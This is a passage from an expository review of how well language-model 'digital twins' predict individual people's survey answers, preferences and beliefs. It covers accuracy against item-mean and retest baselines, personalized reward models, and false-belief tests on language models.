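The newer model, Opus, did about four points better whatever the prompt contained, seemingly because its answers were more consistent rather than because it understood people better. In a rerun with 100 of the participants, GPT-4o's interview twins gave the same answer twice on only 79 per cent of questions, while Opus twins almost always did. After Park and colleagues corrected for this noise, they couldn't distinguish the two models' scores on the GSS.

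In their interviews, participants stated the answers to about one in ten of the scored questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. For example, a participant who says she is a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Much of this information was redundant. Deleting a random 80 per cent of each interview lowered accuracy only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent, and replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered it by less than a percentage point.

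The GSS mixes opinions with facts about people's lives, so a score on it only partly measures how well a model predicts beliefs. In the original GPT-4o results, the twins correctly predicted marital status for 97 per cent of participants, but views on spending for space exploration for only 33 per cent. They matched 94 per cent of answers about whether a policeman may hit someone who has sworn at him, because nearly everyone gave the same answer. They did not predict which people would answer differently, and the correlation between their answers and participants' was −0.01.

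The twins were no better at predicting generosity. In the economic games, where participants decided how much money to share with others or entrust to them, the Opus twins missed people's choices by 0.27 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, while predicting the average choice for everyone gives an error of 0.28. People's accounts of their own lives and values apparently reveal little about how they will choose in these games.

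Park and colleagues also compared the twins with a conventional statistical method, decision trees trained on other participants' answers to each target question. With about 840 people's answers, the trees reached 72.6 per cent, almost the same as the best Opus twins. With 200, they reached 69.8 per cent, about the same as the interview twins. The advantage of a language model is that it needs no one else's answers to the target question, so it can be used on questions nobody has asked before.

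Where such answers exist, training a language model on them works better still. Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, reached 75.2 per cent after training on participants' answers with their interviews and surveys in the prompt. With only demographic facts in the prompt, it reached 62.2 per cent after the same training, so nearly all of the benefit depended on having each person's interviews and surveys.

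After collecting the data, three of the researchers, including Park, co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of people. They have released their code, and others can apply for access to participants' survey answers. The interviews remain private, so outsiders can't rebuild the interview twins.

### Five hundred answers and nineteen new studies

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) at Columbia University made a public alternative, *Twin-2K-500*. They surveyed 2,058 Americans in four waves in early 2025, for almost two and a half hours in total. Participants answered 500 questions, including 279 on personality and 85 on reasoning and knowledge. The researchers held out experiments on well-known biases in judgement to test the predictions, and repeated them in the last wave to measure how consistently participants answered. The first twins built from these data were about 72 per cent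 accurate, or 88 per cent of the participants' own retest accuracy.

This measure is more lenient than the one behind the similar-looking GSS result. It gives credit for near misses, so even random answers score well above 0.5. If Ana answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin is off by one of the scale's six steps and scores 0.833.

Peng, Gui and colleagues gave these twins a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026). They invited the participants back for 19 new studies on topics such as privacy, hiring by algorithm and sharing misinformation, and 1,784 people took part. The researchers registered their 164 outcomes in advance. The main twins used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with all of a person's earlier answers in the prompt.

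| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Twins given hundreds of answers about a person were no more accurate than twins given 14 demographic facts; the difference of 0.002 could easily be chance. The hundreds of answers did improve the correlation, which measures whether people who give higher answers also have twins that give higher answers. But the correlation was still low, at 0.197, which means that the twins' answers account for about 4 per cent of the variation between people on a typical question.

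Correlation can improve even when accuracy does not. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might predict 3 for both. Full twins might predict 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but is still off by one point each time. The full twins would be more useful to a researcher who wants to know which customers are more anxious, but not to an assistant that has to estimate how anxious Ana is.

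Park and colleagues report much higher correlations, such as 0.83 for personality in the interview twins, but they calculated them differently. For each person, they checked whether the twin scored high on the right traits and low on the right ones. A twin can do fairly well on this just by scoring higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism, as most people do. Peng and colleagues instead checked, for each question, whether the twins' answers were higher for people who gave higher answers themselves. When Park and colleagues also calculated correlations across people, the figure dropped from 0.83 to 0.56 for personality and from 0.48 to 0.11 for the economic games. The correlation across people is more relevant for a system that is supposed to represent Ana rather than a typical commuter.

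### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues went on to look for patterns in the twins' mistakes, and describe five.

The first is insufficient individuation, meaning that the twins differ from one another less than people do. Their answers were less spread out than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins' answers were also closer to those of a model given no information about the person (an average distance of 0.175) than to the person's own answers (0.252).

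Some of this is unavoidable, and I think the low spread is weaker evidence against twins than it looks.

A forecaster who is unsure about someone should guess near the average. The decision trees in Park and colleagues' study also gave answers with only 0.85 times the spread of people's answers. This low spread matters more to someone who wants a realistic population than to someone who wants the best guess about one person.

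The second distortion is stereotyping. The full twins' answers were closest to those of the demographic twins (0.132), even though only 14 of the 500 questions were about demographics. Scimex's news release about the research, *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, describes this as answering like an average woman instead of a particular woman.

The twins also showed representation bias. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes or moderate political views.

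The twins also had ideological biases. They were more likely than their human counterparts to say that people are fair and can be trusted, and they were more accepting of algorithms that screen job applicants. But they rated ideas as less creative when told that a human had come up with them.

The last distortion, hyper-rationality, matters most for anyone interested in false beliefs. On questions with a correct answer, such as those about fees and surcharges, the twins tended to answer perfectly where people made mistakes. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, report an example from the Twin-2K-500 data. One experiment asks people to estimate the number of African countries after seeing a high or low number, which normally pulls their estimates towards it. Twins built with Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct figure, 54, in 99.95 per cent of cases. Such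 a twin would presumably predict that Ana will be at the stop by 7:40, if the model had the new timetable.

Zhang and Ma tested six models on 16 such effects that Toubia and colleagues had observed in people. Google's Gemma 4 reproduced the fewest (five) and DeepSeek V4-Flash the most (eleven). But a model may reproduce an effect only because it has read about it. Peng and colleagues' twins strongly preferred default options in a classic experiment but not in a new one designed to test the same thing.

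### Do better twins remove the distortions?

Park and colleagues checked their Opus 5.5 twins for the same five problems. Twins given only demographic facts matched the answers of a model given no information about the person more often (75 per cent) than they matched the person's own answers (61 per cent). Twins given both interviews and survey answers matched the person more often (73 per cent) than the model (64 per cent). They also matched the person slightly more often than a demographic prediction, whereas twins given only survey answers still matched the demographic prediction slightly more often.

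Accuracy still varied with education, but no more than people's own consistency did. People who hadn't finished high school were harder to predict partly because they changed more of their answers within two weeks. Hyper-rationality in the economic games didn't improve.

The two groups' results are therefore less contradictory than they look, but it isn't clear why they differ. A newer model is probably not the whole explanation, since Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro and got modest results from each. The questions may matter more, since Park and colleagues' survey twins predicted each GSS answer from a person's other GSS answers, while Peng and colleagues asked about topics quite unlike anything in the prompt. Testing the interview twins on Peng and colleagues' questions would help settle this.

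### Which information helps most

Several studies suggest that the relevance of the information a model receives about a person matters more than the amount. Zhang and Ma varied what their models received before predicting answers to a personality questionnaire. Models given only the information most closely related to personality did nearly as well as models given everything, and occasionally better. Models given only demographic facts did much worse. In Park and colleagues' data, people's other survey answers predicted their attitudes better than interviews did, but interviews were better for predicting answers about work, background, religion and social class.

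In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) used open-weight models, including Qwen 3 and Gemma 4, to build twins of 500 respondents to the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey not designed for this purpose. The panel has interviewed the same households for decades and has over 900 answers per person from 2023 alone. Kinzinger and Hartmann tested the twins on 183 held-out questions. More answers in the prompt always helped, but the last quarter of them added little. The raw list of questions and answers worked better than a written summary of the person, at least when the model had all of the data.

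Their best accuracy was 78.8 per cent. Their best correlation was 0.590, three times Peng and colleagues' figure, and both correlations were calculated across people. The panel asks about things like jobs, families and household equipment, which are stable and closely connected, so a person's other answers often predict them. The higher correlation therefore doesn't show that German households are easier to predict. Predicting that someone owns a dishwasher is useful for market research, but it isn't evidence that a model has represented a belief.

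Malone and colleagues, whose debate-website data came up earlier, tested how well open-weight models predicted a person's opinions when given their demographic facts, their earlier stances, both or neither. Each kind of information helped, and the two together usually worked best, but which helped more depended on the topic. This makes sense if some opinions follow from a person's circumstances and others from a wider outlook. Ana's age might help predict her view of pensions, while her views on fuel prices would be a better guide to her view of a carbon tax.

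### How beliefs hang together

To predict one belief from another, a system needs information about which beliefs go together. One source is a belief network, which is estimated from survey data and links opinions that tend to occur in the same people. In *Beyond Demographics*, Chuang and colleagues (2024) estimated a network for 64 topics, which fell into nine clusters. They then gave simulated people a single opinion and asked for their views on the other topics. That opinion greatly improved the match with real people on topics in the same cluster, but not on topics outside it. Demographic facts alone didn't produce a good match.

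Ma and Powell (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, tested whether models rely on similar wording to predict people's opinions. It takes little insight, for example, to predict that someone who wants stricter gun laws also wants background checks. GPT-4o did better when two statements resembled each other, but it could still make useful predictions when they didn't. This is possible because opinions on quite different subjects can be strongly associated.

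However, models tend to exaggerate how strongly people's beliefs are correlated. Among Park and colleagues' participants, the average strength of the correlation between two GSS answers was 0.12. Among the Opus twins given demographic facts it was 0.36, and even among those given interviews and survey answers it was 0.21. The twins' attitudes were also too closely tied to political ideology. The average correlation between ideology and attitudes was 0.26 for the participants, 0.57 for the demographic twins and 0.38 for the twins given the most information. The decision trees also exaggerated the correlations between answers, though less, so part of the excess comes from prediction itself.

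This makes twins least reliable for people whose opinions don't fit the usual combinations. One of Park and colleagues' participants was a Republican who agreed with his party on immigration and drug policy but supported abortion rights and legal marijuana. A twin would probably have got his views on abortion and marijuana wrong if he hadn't mentioned them. Similarly, a model told that Ana supports a carbon tax may attribute other environmentalist opinions to her that she doesn't hold.

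### Simulating a change of mind

All of these tests treat a person's beliefs as fixed. Predicting how those beliefs will change is harder, and simulated people seem to react too much to some things and too little to others.

Park and colleagues' five experiments measured how much participants' answers depended on which version of a story or situation they read. One tested whether people judge a harm more severely if they think someone intended it. The Opus twins usually reacted in the right direction, but too strongly. Twins given demographic facts exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, and those given interviews and survey answers by 4.9. A company that tested a message on such twins would greatly overestimate how many minds it would change.

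Zhang and Ma tested models on a survey that followed Americans through the COVID-19 pandemic, telling the models the date or what was happening when people answered. The models usually recognised the date and the events, but their predictions hardly improved. DeepSeek V4-Flash's accuracy stayed between 0.765 and 0.770 whatever the researchers told it.

People also change their minds by talking to each other. *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, an earlier study by Chuang and colleagues, describes groups of simulated people who exchanged messages about claims such as "global warming is a hoax". The groups tended to converge on the scientifically accurate view, even when some members started out firmly against it. Opinions stayed divided only when the researchers instructed the simulated people to favour information that confirmed what they already believed. Real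 groups often stay divided without any such instruction, so a simulation like this would make a false belief look much easier to correct than it is.

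## Knowing the person versus knowing people in general

A system that has only one or two of Ana's answers should usually base its guess about her mostly on other people. That guess may be quite good even though it contains almost no information about Ana. This is largely why researchers can study the same digital twins and disagree about whether they work.

### How much weight one person's answers deserve

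Suppose a program must estimate how strongly Ana supports environmental policies in general, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average level of support is 50, and people's true levels vary around it with a standard deviation, τ (tau), of 15. A person's single answers also vary around their own true level, with a standard deviation, σ (sigma), of 20, because questions differ and people are inconsistent.

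Ana has given one answer, 80. Across people in general, treating a single answer as the person's level gives a typical error of 20 points, while ignoring it and guessing the group average of 50 gives a typical error of 15. So with only one answer from Ana, the group average is the better estimate of her level. With two answers, their average has a typical error of about 14, slightly better than the group average.

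Partial pooling does better than either guess by combining them:

estimate = *w* × her average + (1 − *w*) × group average

*w* = τ² / (τ² + σ²/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of answers she has given. With one answer, *w* is 225 / (225 + 400) = 0.36, so the estimate is 0.36 × 80 + 0.64 × 50 = 60.8, and the typical error falls to 12 points. If she gives four answers that average 80, *w* rises to 225 / (225 + 100) = 0.69 and the estimate rises to about 70.8.

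The weight also depends on how much people differ. If τ were 5 instead of 15, Ana's single answer of 80 would move the estimate only to 51.8, because in a population that nearly agrees, a surprising answer is probably a fluke. That assumption is right for most people but wrong for anyone whose views really are unusual. If Ana's true level is 80 and τ is 15, the estimate after one answer will be 19 points too low on average. Partial pooling reduces the average error across the population but increases it for people far from the average.

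A more specific group can reduce this problem. If Ana cycles at weekends and cyclists average 65, the program can pull its estimate for her towards 65 instead of 50. Grundy's stereotypes worked this way, and a language model with Ana's age and occupation in its prompt presumably does something similar, although nobody set its weights by hand.

### Borrowing from people with similar answers

Partial pooling estimates only Ana's general level of support for policies. Collaborative filtering, the method behind many online shops' recommendations, can predict which policies she likes more than other people do. It starts from a table with a row for each person, a column for each item and many missing answers. The simplest version fills these gaps with the answers of similar people.

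A common refinement, called low-rank matrix factorisation, replaces the search for similar people with a few numbers per person and per item:

prediction = item mean + sum of (person's score × item's weight)

Suppose the table shows that people who want cheaper buses also tend to favour a carbon tax and oppose new roads. The program gives the carbon tax a weight of +5 on this pattern and new roads a weight of −8. Ana's answers about buses give her a score of 2. If the mean answer is 66 for the tax and 55 for roads, the program predicts that she will answer 66 + (5 × 2) = 76 for the tax and 55 − (8 × 2) = 39 for roads. It needs few answers from Ana because other people's answers have already set the weights.

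This works badly for someone with a rare combination of opinions. Unlike a language model, it also can't handle a question that nobody has answered, since that question has no mean or weight.

### Splitting an answer into its parts

Ahn and colleagues worked out how much of the twins' success comes from people in general. They divided each answer into four parts. The numbers in this example are invented:

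| Question | Item mean | Person signal | Person-by-item signal | Noise | Ana's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax | 66 | −2 | +9 | −3 | 70 |
| Cheaper parking | 58 | −2 | −16 | +5 | 45 |
| Longer school days | 40 | −2 | +7 | −1 | 44 |

The item mean is the average human answer, and the other parts add up to Ana's deviation from it. Her person signal is −2 because she tends to answer slightly lower than other people across questions. The person-by-item signal is the rest of her stable difference from others on that question. Noise is the part that would change if someone asked her again. Researchers observe only the final column, but they can estimate the typical size of each part if many people answer the same questions twice.

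A program that predicted the mean answer to each question for everyone would guess 66, 58 and 40 for both Ana and her neighbour. Its guesses for Ana would be off by 7 points on average, which many studies would report as 93 per cent accuracy. They would also correlate with her answers at 0.76 across the three questions, simply because a carbon tax is more popular than longer school days.

Peng and colleagues remove this advantage by computing the correlation separately for each question, because the program predicts the same answer to a given question for everyone. Ahn and colleagues achieve much the same thing by subtracting each question's mean from every answer and prediction, then correlating what remains across all questions at once. The square of that correlation is the share of the variance in people's deviations from the mean that the predictions explain.

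They found that this kind of check is rare. Of 52 empirical papers that used language models in place of human respondents, 35 tested only averages, 11 also tested how answers were distributed, and six compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions. None of the six included the item mean as a baseline.

### The item mean beats the twins

Ahn and colleagues applied both tests to four sets of data, mostly using predictions released by the original researchers. Two sets come from Toubia and colleagues' *Twin-2K-500* survey and Peng and colleagues' 19 follow-up studies. The others are an American election survey, with predictions from the 2020 model GPT-3, and a collection of 210 social science experiments. For the experiments, the predictions come from a version of the open-weight model Qwen2.5 trained on 170 of them, and Ahn and colleagues used the other 40 for testing.

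| Data | Language model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | Deviation variance the model explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 follow-up studies | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.44% |
| *Twin-2K-500* | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.28% |
| Election survey | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.77% |
| Social science experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.83% |

(The accuracy measures differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.)

The item mean was more accurate every time. In Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction of Toubia and colleagues' original test, the twins reached 89 per cent of participants' retest accuracy, while the item mean, which uses no information about the participant, reached 92.6 per cent.

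The comparison is a little unfair to the language models, because the baseline uses other people's real answers to the same question. A model that has never seen those answers must estimate the item mean as well as the person's deviation from it, and in the 19 studies its estimates of the item means were off by almost 9 points on average. So losing to the baseline doesn't prove that a model has no information about individuals. The final column of the table is better evidence, and it shows that the models have some, but not much.

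That small amount of explained variance comes from the persona. When Ahn and colleagues matched each participant in the 19 studies with the predictions for another participant in the same study, the explained variance fell from 4.44 per cent to at most 0.036 per cent across 10,000 reshuffles.

In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) came to a similar conclusion from two other evaluations. Their twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which people differed from the average.

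### The retest ceiling

Low scores like these could mean that the models miss something real about people, or that people's deviations are mostly random, so no model could predict them. *Twin-2K-500* can distinguish between these explanations because participants answered 49 of the relevant questions twice, typically about four weeks apart.

If each answer consists of a stable part plus fresh noise, the correlation between a person's two deviations equals the stable part's share of the variance. That correlation was 0.612, so 61.2 per cent of the variance in deviations is stable. Even a perfect model of every participant could explain no more than this share, which is called the retest ceiling. The language model explains 5.28 per cent, less than a tenth of the ceiling. A participant's own earlier answer explains about 37 per cent (0.612 squared), which is below the ceiling because the earlier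 answer also contains noise.

Of the 61.2 points, 54.8 are person-by-item signal and only 6.4 are person signal, so general descriptions of a person are much less useful than one might expect. If a program used partial pooling to estimate a participant's overall tendency from answers to assorted questions, it would give a single answer a weight of about 0.06. Ana's view of school days is almost no help in predicting her view of a carbon tax unless the program has information about how the two are connected.

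Ahn and colleagues estimate that the language model recovered about a third of the person signal but only a tenth of the person-by-item signal. Participants' earlier answers recovered 58 per cent of the person-by-item signal. Some of the stability may come from people remembering their earlier answers, or misreading a question the same way twice, but this seems unlikely to explain most of such a large gap.

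### Missing information or unused information

More information about the person did help. In the 19 studies, GPT-4.1 explained 0.10 per cent of the variance in deviations with an empty persona, 2.19 per cent with demographic facts and 4.44 per cent with a participant's full survey record. But the full record held hundreds of answers, so each one added little on average.

The records contain more information than the language models extracted. Ahn and colleagues also used them in a ridge regression, a weighted sum that keeps the weights small to avoid fitting noise. It explained 9.00 per cent of the variance in the 19 studies, about twice as much as the language models did, and 15.35 per cent in *Twin-2K-500*, about three times as much.

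For each target question, the regression learned its weights from the answers of other participants, often more than a thousand of them. The language model had no such answers and had to guess how, say, a person's thriftiness relates to her opinion of hiring algorithms, so the comparison doesn't show that it read the records badly. The regression shows that the records contain information that a method can use if it learns these connections from data, but not that GPT-4.1 could have found that information unaided. A more flexible method might find more than the regression's 15.35 per cent. Still, that figure is only a quarter of the retest ceiling, so the records probably lack much of what distinguishes one person's answers from another's.

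The results differed greatly by type of question. In *Twin-2K-500*, participants said how strongly they supported ten policies and estimated what percentage of the public supported each one. For each type of question, the table shows how much person-by-item signal existed and how much the language model recovered, both as percentages of the variance in deviations for that type.

| Questions | Person-by-item signal | Recovered by the model |
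|---|---|---|
| Own support for ten policies | 55.7 | 13.4 |
| Estimates of public support | 33.9 | 1.5 |
| Other 29 questions | 49.7 | 0.4 |

The model did fairly well on political opinions, probably because the personas contained related information and political opinions tend to occur in familiar combinations. The pattern was the same in the election survey, where GPT-3 explained 21 per cent of the variance in ideology and 19 per cent in party identification, but only 0.05 per cent in patriotism.

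The estimates of public support are more relevant to false beliefs because, unlike support for a policy, they can be wrong. People evidently make stable errors of their own, and the model predicted almost none of them. The two sets of questions used different answer scales, so the comparison isn't exact, but it is a reason to doubt that a twin that predicts Ana's politics can also predict what she is mistaken about.

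Fine-tuning, or further training of the language model, reduced the person-by-item signal recovered in two of the data sets. Peng and colleagues had trained GPT-4.1 to reproduce participants' earlier answers. Afterwards the signal fell from 4.31 to 1.71 points, even though the spread of the model's predictions rose from 63 to 93 per cent of the human spread. The twins had become more different from one another without becoming more like the people they represented. In *Twin-2K-500* the signal fell from 5.67 to 0.52 points.

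Park and colleagues' more successful fine-tuning trained the model on people's answers to the target questions. Training may therefore help mainly by teaching a model how answers to those questions relate to everything else about a person. In the social science experiments, one fine-tuned model explained 7.57 per cent of the variance on the studies in its training data and 0.73 per cent on new studies, where GPT-4o-mini without fine-tuning explained 1.77 per cent.

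The choice of model mattered less. Ahn and colleagues scored 23 combinations of model, persona and settings in the 19 studies. Full-record twins using GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro explained between 2.19 and 3.44 per cent, compared with 3.05 per cent for GPT-4.1 at its default settings. However, Ahn and colleagues tested none of the stronger models released during 2026, and none of the twins was based on an interview.

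Both gaps matter, because Park and colleagues' Claude Opus 5.5 twins, which had interviews and survey answers, easily beat a similar baseline, the most common answer. The item-mean result therefore describes twins that had to predict answers on subjects their personas barely covered. It should hold wherever that is the case, but not for language models in general.

### A separate variable for each user

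Developers of chat assistants face the same problem with preferences. They usually train an assistant with a reward model, a network that scores possible responses. People choose between pairs of responses, and the developers adjust the reward model until the chosen responses score higher. The standard formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

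If a reward model scores one response a point higher than another, the predicted probability that a person will prefer the higher-scoring response is 0.73. If Ana always prefers the shorter response and her neighbour always prefers the longer one, a single reward model trained on both people's choices will score short and long responses about equally, which suits neither person.

Training a separate reward model for each user avoids this, but Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that it took about 25 times as much data as a method that shares information between users. Methods that share information in this way are a form of collaborative filtering. The reward model computes the same few features of each response for everyone, and each user has their own weight for each feature. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences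 with Reward Features* (2025) shows how to fit a new user's weights from a few dozen choices.

Variational preference learning, from Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, uses a neural network to infer the user's variable:

1. An encoder reads several of the user's past choices.
2. It produces a short list of numbers, along with a measure of uncertainty about each.
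3. The reward model takes these numbers as an extra input when it scores a response.
4. During training, a penalty discourages the numbers from straying far from a common starting point, much as partial pooling pulls estimates towards the group.

The variable can end up carrying no information about the user. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the encoder sometimes produced the same numbers for every user, so the system acted as a single reward model. They detected this by reversing all of a user's choices. An encoder that represents preferences should produce roughly opposite numbers for the reversed choices, but when the encoder had failed this way, its output didn't change.

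On data with four types of simulated user, the collapsed system predicted 57.1 per cent of choices, no better than an ordinary reward model at 57.4 per cent. When Kim and Kim trained the encoder to give opposite users opposite numbers, accuracy rose to 62.2 per cent.

### Simulated users and real ones

Personal reward models tend to do well when researchers have built the disagreements into the data. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three data sets. The gains were largest on a set of simulated users with deliberately opposed tastes. On summaries judged by five real annotators who mostly agreed, nearly all the methods performed about the same. Dong and colleagues point out that the possible gain is limited to the gap between a shared model's accuracy and the consistency of people's own choices, the retest ceiling described earlier.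 Simulated users are perfectly consistent, so they leave more room for improvement than real people do.

Results with real users have been weaker. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on people who had rated chatbot responses, most of whom had made fewer than 25 usable choices. On PRISM, a data set with participants from many countries, variational preference learning reached 58.2 per cent accuracy with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. An ordinary reward model that treated everyone alike reached 64.3 per cent, though it had more training data.

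Ryan and colleagues use a language model to generate possible reasons for each of a user's choices, keep those that help predict the user's other choices, and turn them into a written description of the user. In the best case, adding examples of the user's choices to the prompt of a language model acting as judge raised its accuracy on PRISM from 54.4 to 57.8 per cent, but that prompt did not include the written description. Adding the descriptions to the ordinary reward model made no clear difference.

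The researchers also checked the descriptions against what participants had said they wanted from a chatbot. With the largest model, a second language model judged that 56 per cent matched the right person, but also that 46 or 47 per cent matched a person picked at random. Like horoscopes, these descriptions must contain much that is true of almost anyone, and someone who read only her own might think it far more specific to her than it is.

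Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, ran the most direct test. Their method splits each user's weights in two:

user's weights = shared weights + personal deviation

A penalty keeps the deviation small unless the user's choices justify it, so this is effectively partial pooling. They applied it to PRISM and to 200 users from a larger data set, Community Alignment, half of whom had made at least 225 choices. On Community Alignment, setting every personal deviation to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. On both data sets, another user's fitted preferences predicted a person's choices about as well as the person's own did. The results did not change when they removed the penalty or looked only at the users with the most data.

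To check whether this result was due to a failure of the method, Eldagla and colleagues planted artificial preferences in the PRISM data. Accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent, which shows that the method could find strong individual preferences with that amount of data. They accept that it might miss weaker preferences, or ones that their reward model doesn't encode. People's preferences between responses may also depend heavily on the particular question, as their survey answers do, in which case one fixed set of weights per user would capture little of them.

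Shenfeld and colleagues had earlier reported more encouraging results, with gains of 10 to 15 per cent over a shared model from fewer than ten answers per user, on data that included PRISM. It isn't clear why the two groups disagree. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) also reported high accuracy, for a method that uses shared features and personal weights, but Eldagla and colleagues found that this was largely due to a formatting error in the released code. The code formatted the rejected responses as programming lists, with brackets and quotation marks, and the preferred ones as plain text, so a model could pick the preferred response from the punctuation alone. With the formatting corrected, accuracy fell from about 98 to about 59 per cent.

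### Checks for a claim to model individuals

The right tests depend on the claim. A company that only wants average opinion doesn't need to predict Ana, and the *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) accordingly asks researchers to choose from its eleven tests according to how they intend to use the results. But anyone who claims to model individual people should report at least these checks:

- **A prediction that ignores the person.** For survey answers, this is the average or most common answer among other people. For preferences, it is a shared reward model trained on the same data.
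- **A score on deviations.** Correlations should compare different people on the same question, or use answers from which the item mean has been subtracted.
- **Someone else's profile.** If the system does about as well when it receives a random other person's data, it isn't using the person's own.
- **Demographic facts alone.** Otherwise a long interview or survey record may get credit for what the person's age and education would have predicted.
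- **A retest.** Without one, nobody can tell whether a low score reflects a poor model or inconsistent people. The ceiling should apply to the deviations, since raw agreement flatters any system that predicts averages.
- **A simple statistical model with the same records**, where other people's answers to the question exist. It gives a minimum for how much the records could have revealed.
- **A search for leaks.** The person's data shouldn't contain the answer in other words, and nothing about the format should give it away.
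- **A planted signal, if the result is negative.** This shows whether the method could have detected individual differences of a given size.
- **The links between answers.** Simulated people can give realistic answers to each question separately and still combine them unrealistically. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) advises treating links that are tidier than those in human data as a failure.
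- **Separate results for unusual answers and for factual mistakes.** A system can pass every other check on the strength of political opinions and still expect Ana to know that her bus leaves at 7:40.

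## Controlled tests: does a model keep track of a belief it takes to be false?

In the survey studies, digital twins tended to give correct answers to questions that the people they represented got wrong. Controlled tests can check more directly whether language models have trouble keeping track of other people's false beliefs, because the researcher decides what an invented character believes. But the character has no habits, history or odd opinions for a system to learn.

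### The false-belief task

The usual test comes from child psychology, where Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced it in 1983. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. A child who understands that Sally didn't see this will say that Sally will look in the basket when she comes back.

Sally's belief has to be false for the test to work. If she had watched Anne move the marble to the box, a child could correctly say she would look there just by keeping track of the marble.

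A careful test also includes stories in which the character sees someone move the object. Otherwise, a system could get full marks by always naming the place where the object started.

### Early passes and altered stories

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) reviews the dispute over how well language models do on this task. In February 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that they performed about as well as children, and suggested that theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, might have emerged in them spontaneously. In a fuller version published in 2024, GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of his tasks. Also in 2024, another group found that GPT-4 matched or beat people on a wider set of tests, including tests of false beliefs and misdirection.

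Tomer Ullman replied to Kosinski within the month, showing that small changes to the stories, such as making a container transparent, could make the models fail. If the box is glass, Sally will see the marble as soon as she walks in, so "the basket" is the wrong answer. Natalie Shapira and colleagues later found similar weaknesses in a broader set of stress tests.

The obvious explanation for both results is that the training text contains many stories like Sally's, along with discussions of the test itself. A model could learn that when someone leaves the room and an object moves, the story usually continues with the object's first location. That pattern gives the right answer until a detail changes what the character can see. But a failure on an altered story is also hard to interpret, since a model might keep track of Sally's belief and still not infer that she can see through glass. Jennifer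 Hu and colleagues argued in 2025 that many of these evaluations don't distinguish performance on a task from the underlying ability.

### Results from 41 open-weight models

Much of this work used a few commercial models whose training data outsiders couldn't inspect. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, instead tested 41 models with downloadable weights, using passages that some of the researchers had written for an earlier study. Each passage stopped just before its last word, as in "John looks for the book in the". The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to "box", where John had left the book, and "basket", where someone else had moved it. "Box" should be more probable if John was out of the room during the move, and "basket" if he saw it. The 192 passages also varied which place was mentioned first and which was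 mentioned last, so a model couldn't succeed by repeating the most recent one.

In 14 of the 41 models, the probabilities clearly depended on whether the character had seen the move. The best models got 74.5 per cent of passages right and the average was 56.4 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The 613 people who had each read one passage got 82.7 per cent right. Model accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of parameters. All 41 models were small by the standards of 2026 and belonged to older families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, so the results are weak evidence about the limits of today's best models.

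Part of a model's success on these tests can come from their wording. Some passages ended with "John thinks the book is in the" rather than describing where he looks for it. The word "thinks" made models more likely to attribute a false belief to John, and it affected people similarly. This makes sense because people often say "Ana thinks the bus leaves at 8:00" when they know that it doesn't. But the word also had this effect in stories where the character had seen everything.

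Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, followed some of these models through training. They found that models succeeded on false beliefs only late in training, and only if they were large enough and trained on enough text. At the end of the main phase of training, the best of them, OLMo 2 13B, was above chance on false beliefs when the passage included "thinks" and below chance when it didn't. The further training that turns such a model into an assistant considerably improved results on passages without "thinks".

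Rivière and colleagues also changed the final sentence to ask about the person who had moved the object. That person always knows where it is, so the question should be easy. Yet whether the *other* character had seen the move affected OLMo 2 13B's answers about the mover. The model had apparently detected that the story involved a false belief but did not reliably attribute it to the right person. A travel assistant with this fault might warn Ana about the 8:00 bus but then assume the driver also mistakenly expects to leave at 8:00.

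### Answering a question and acting on the answer

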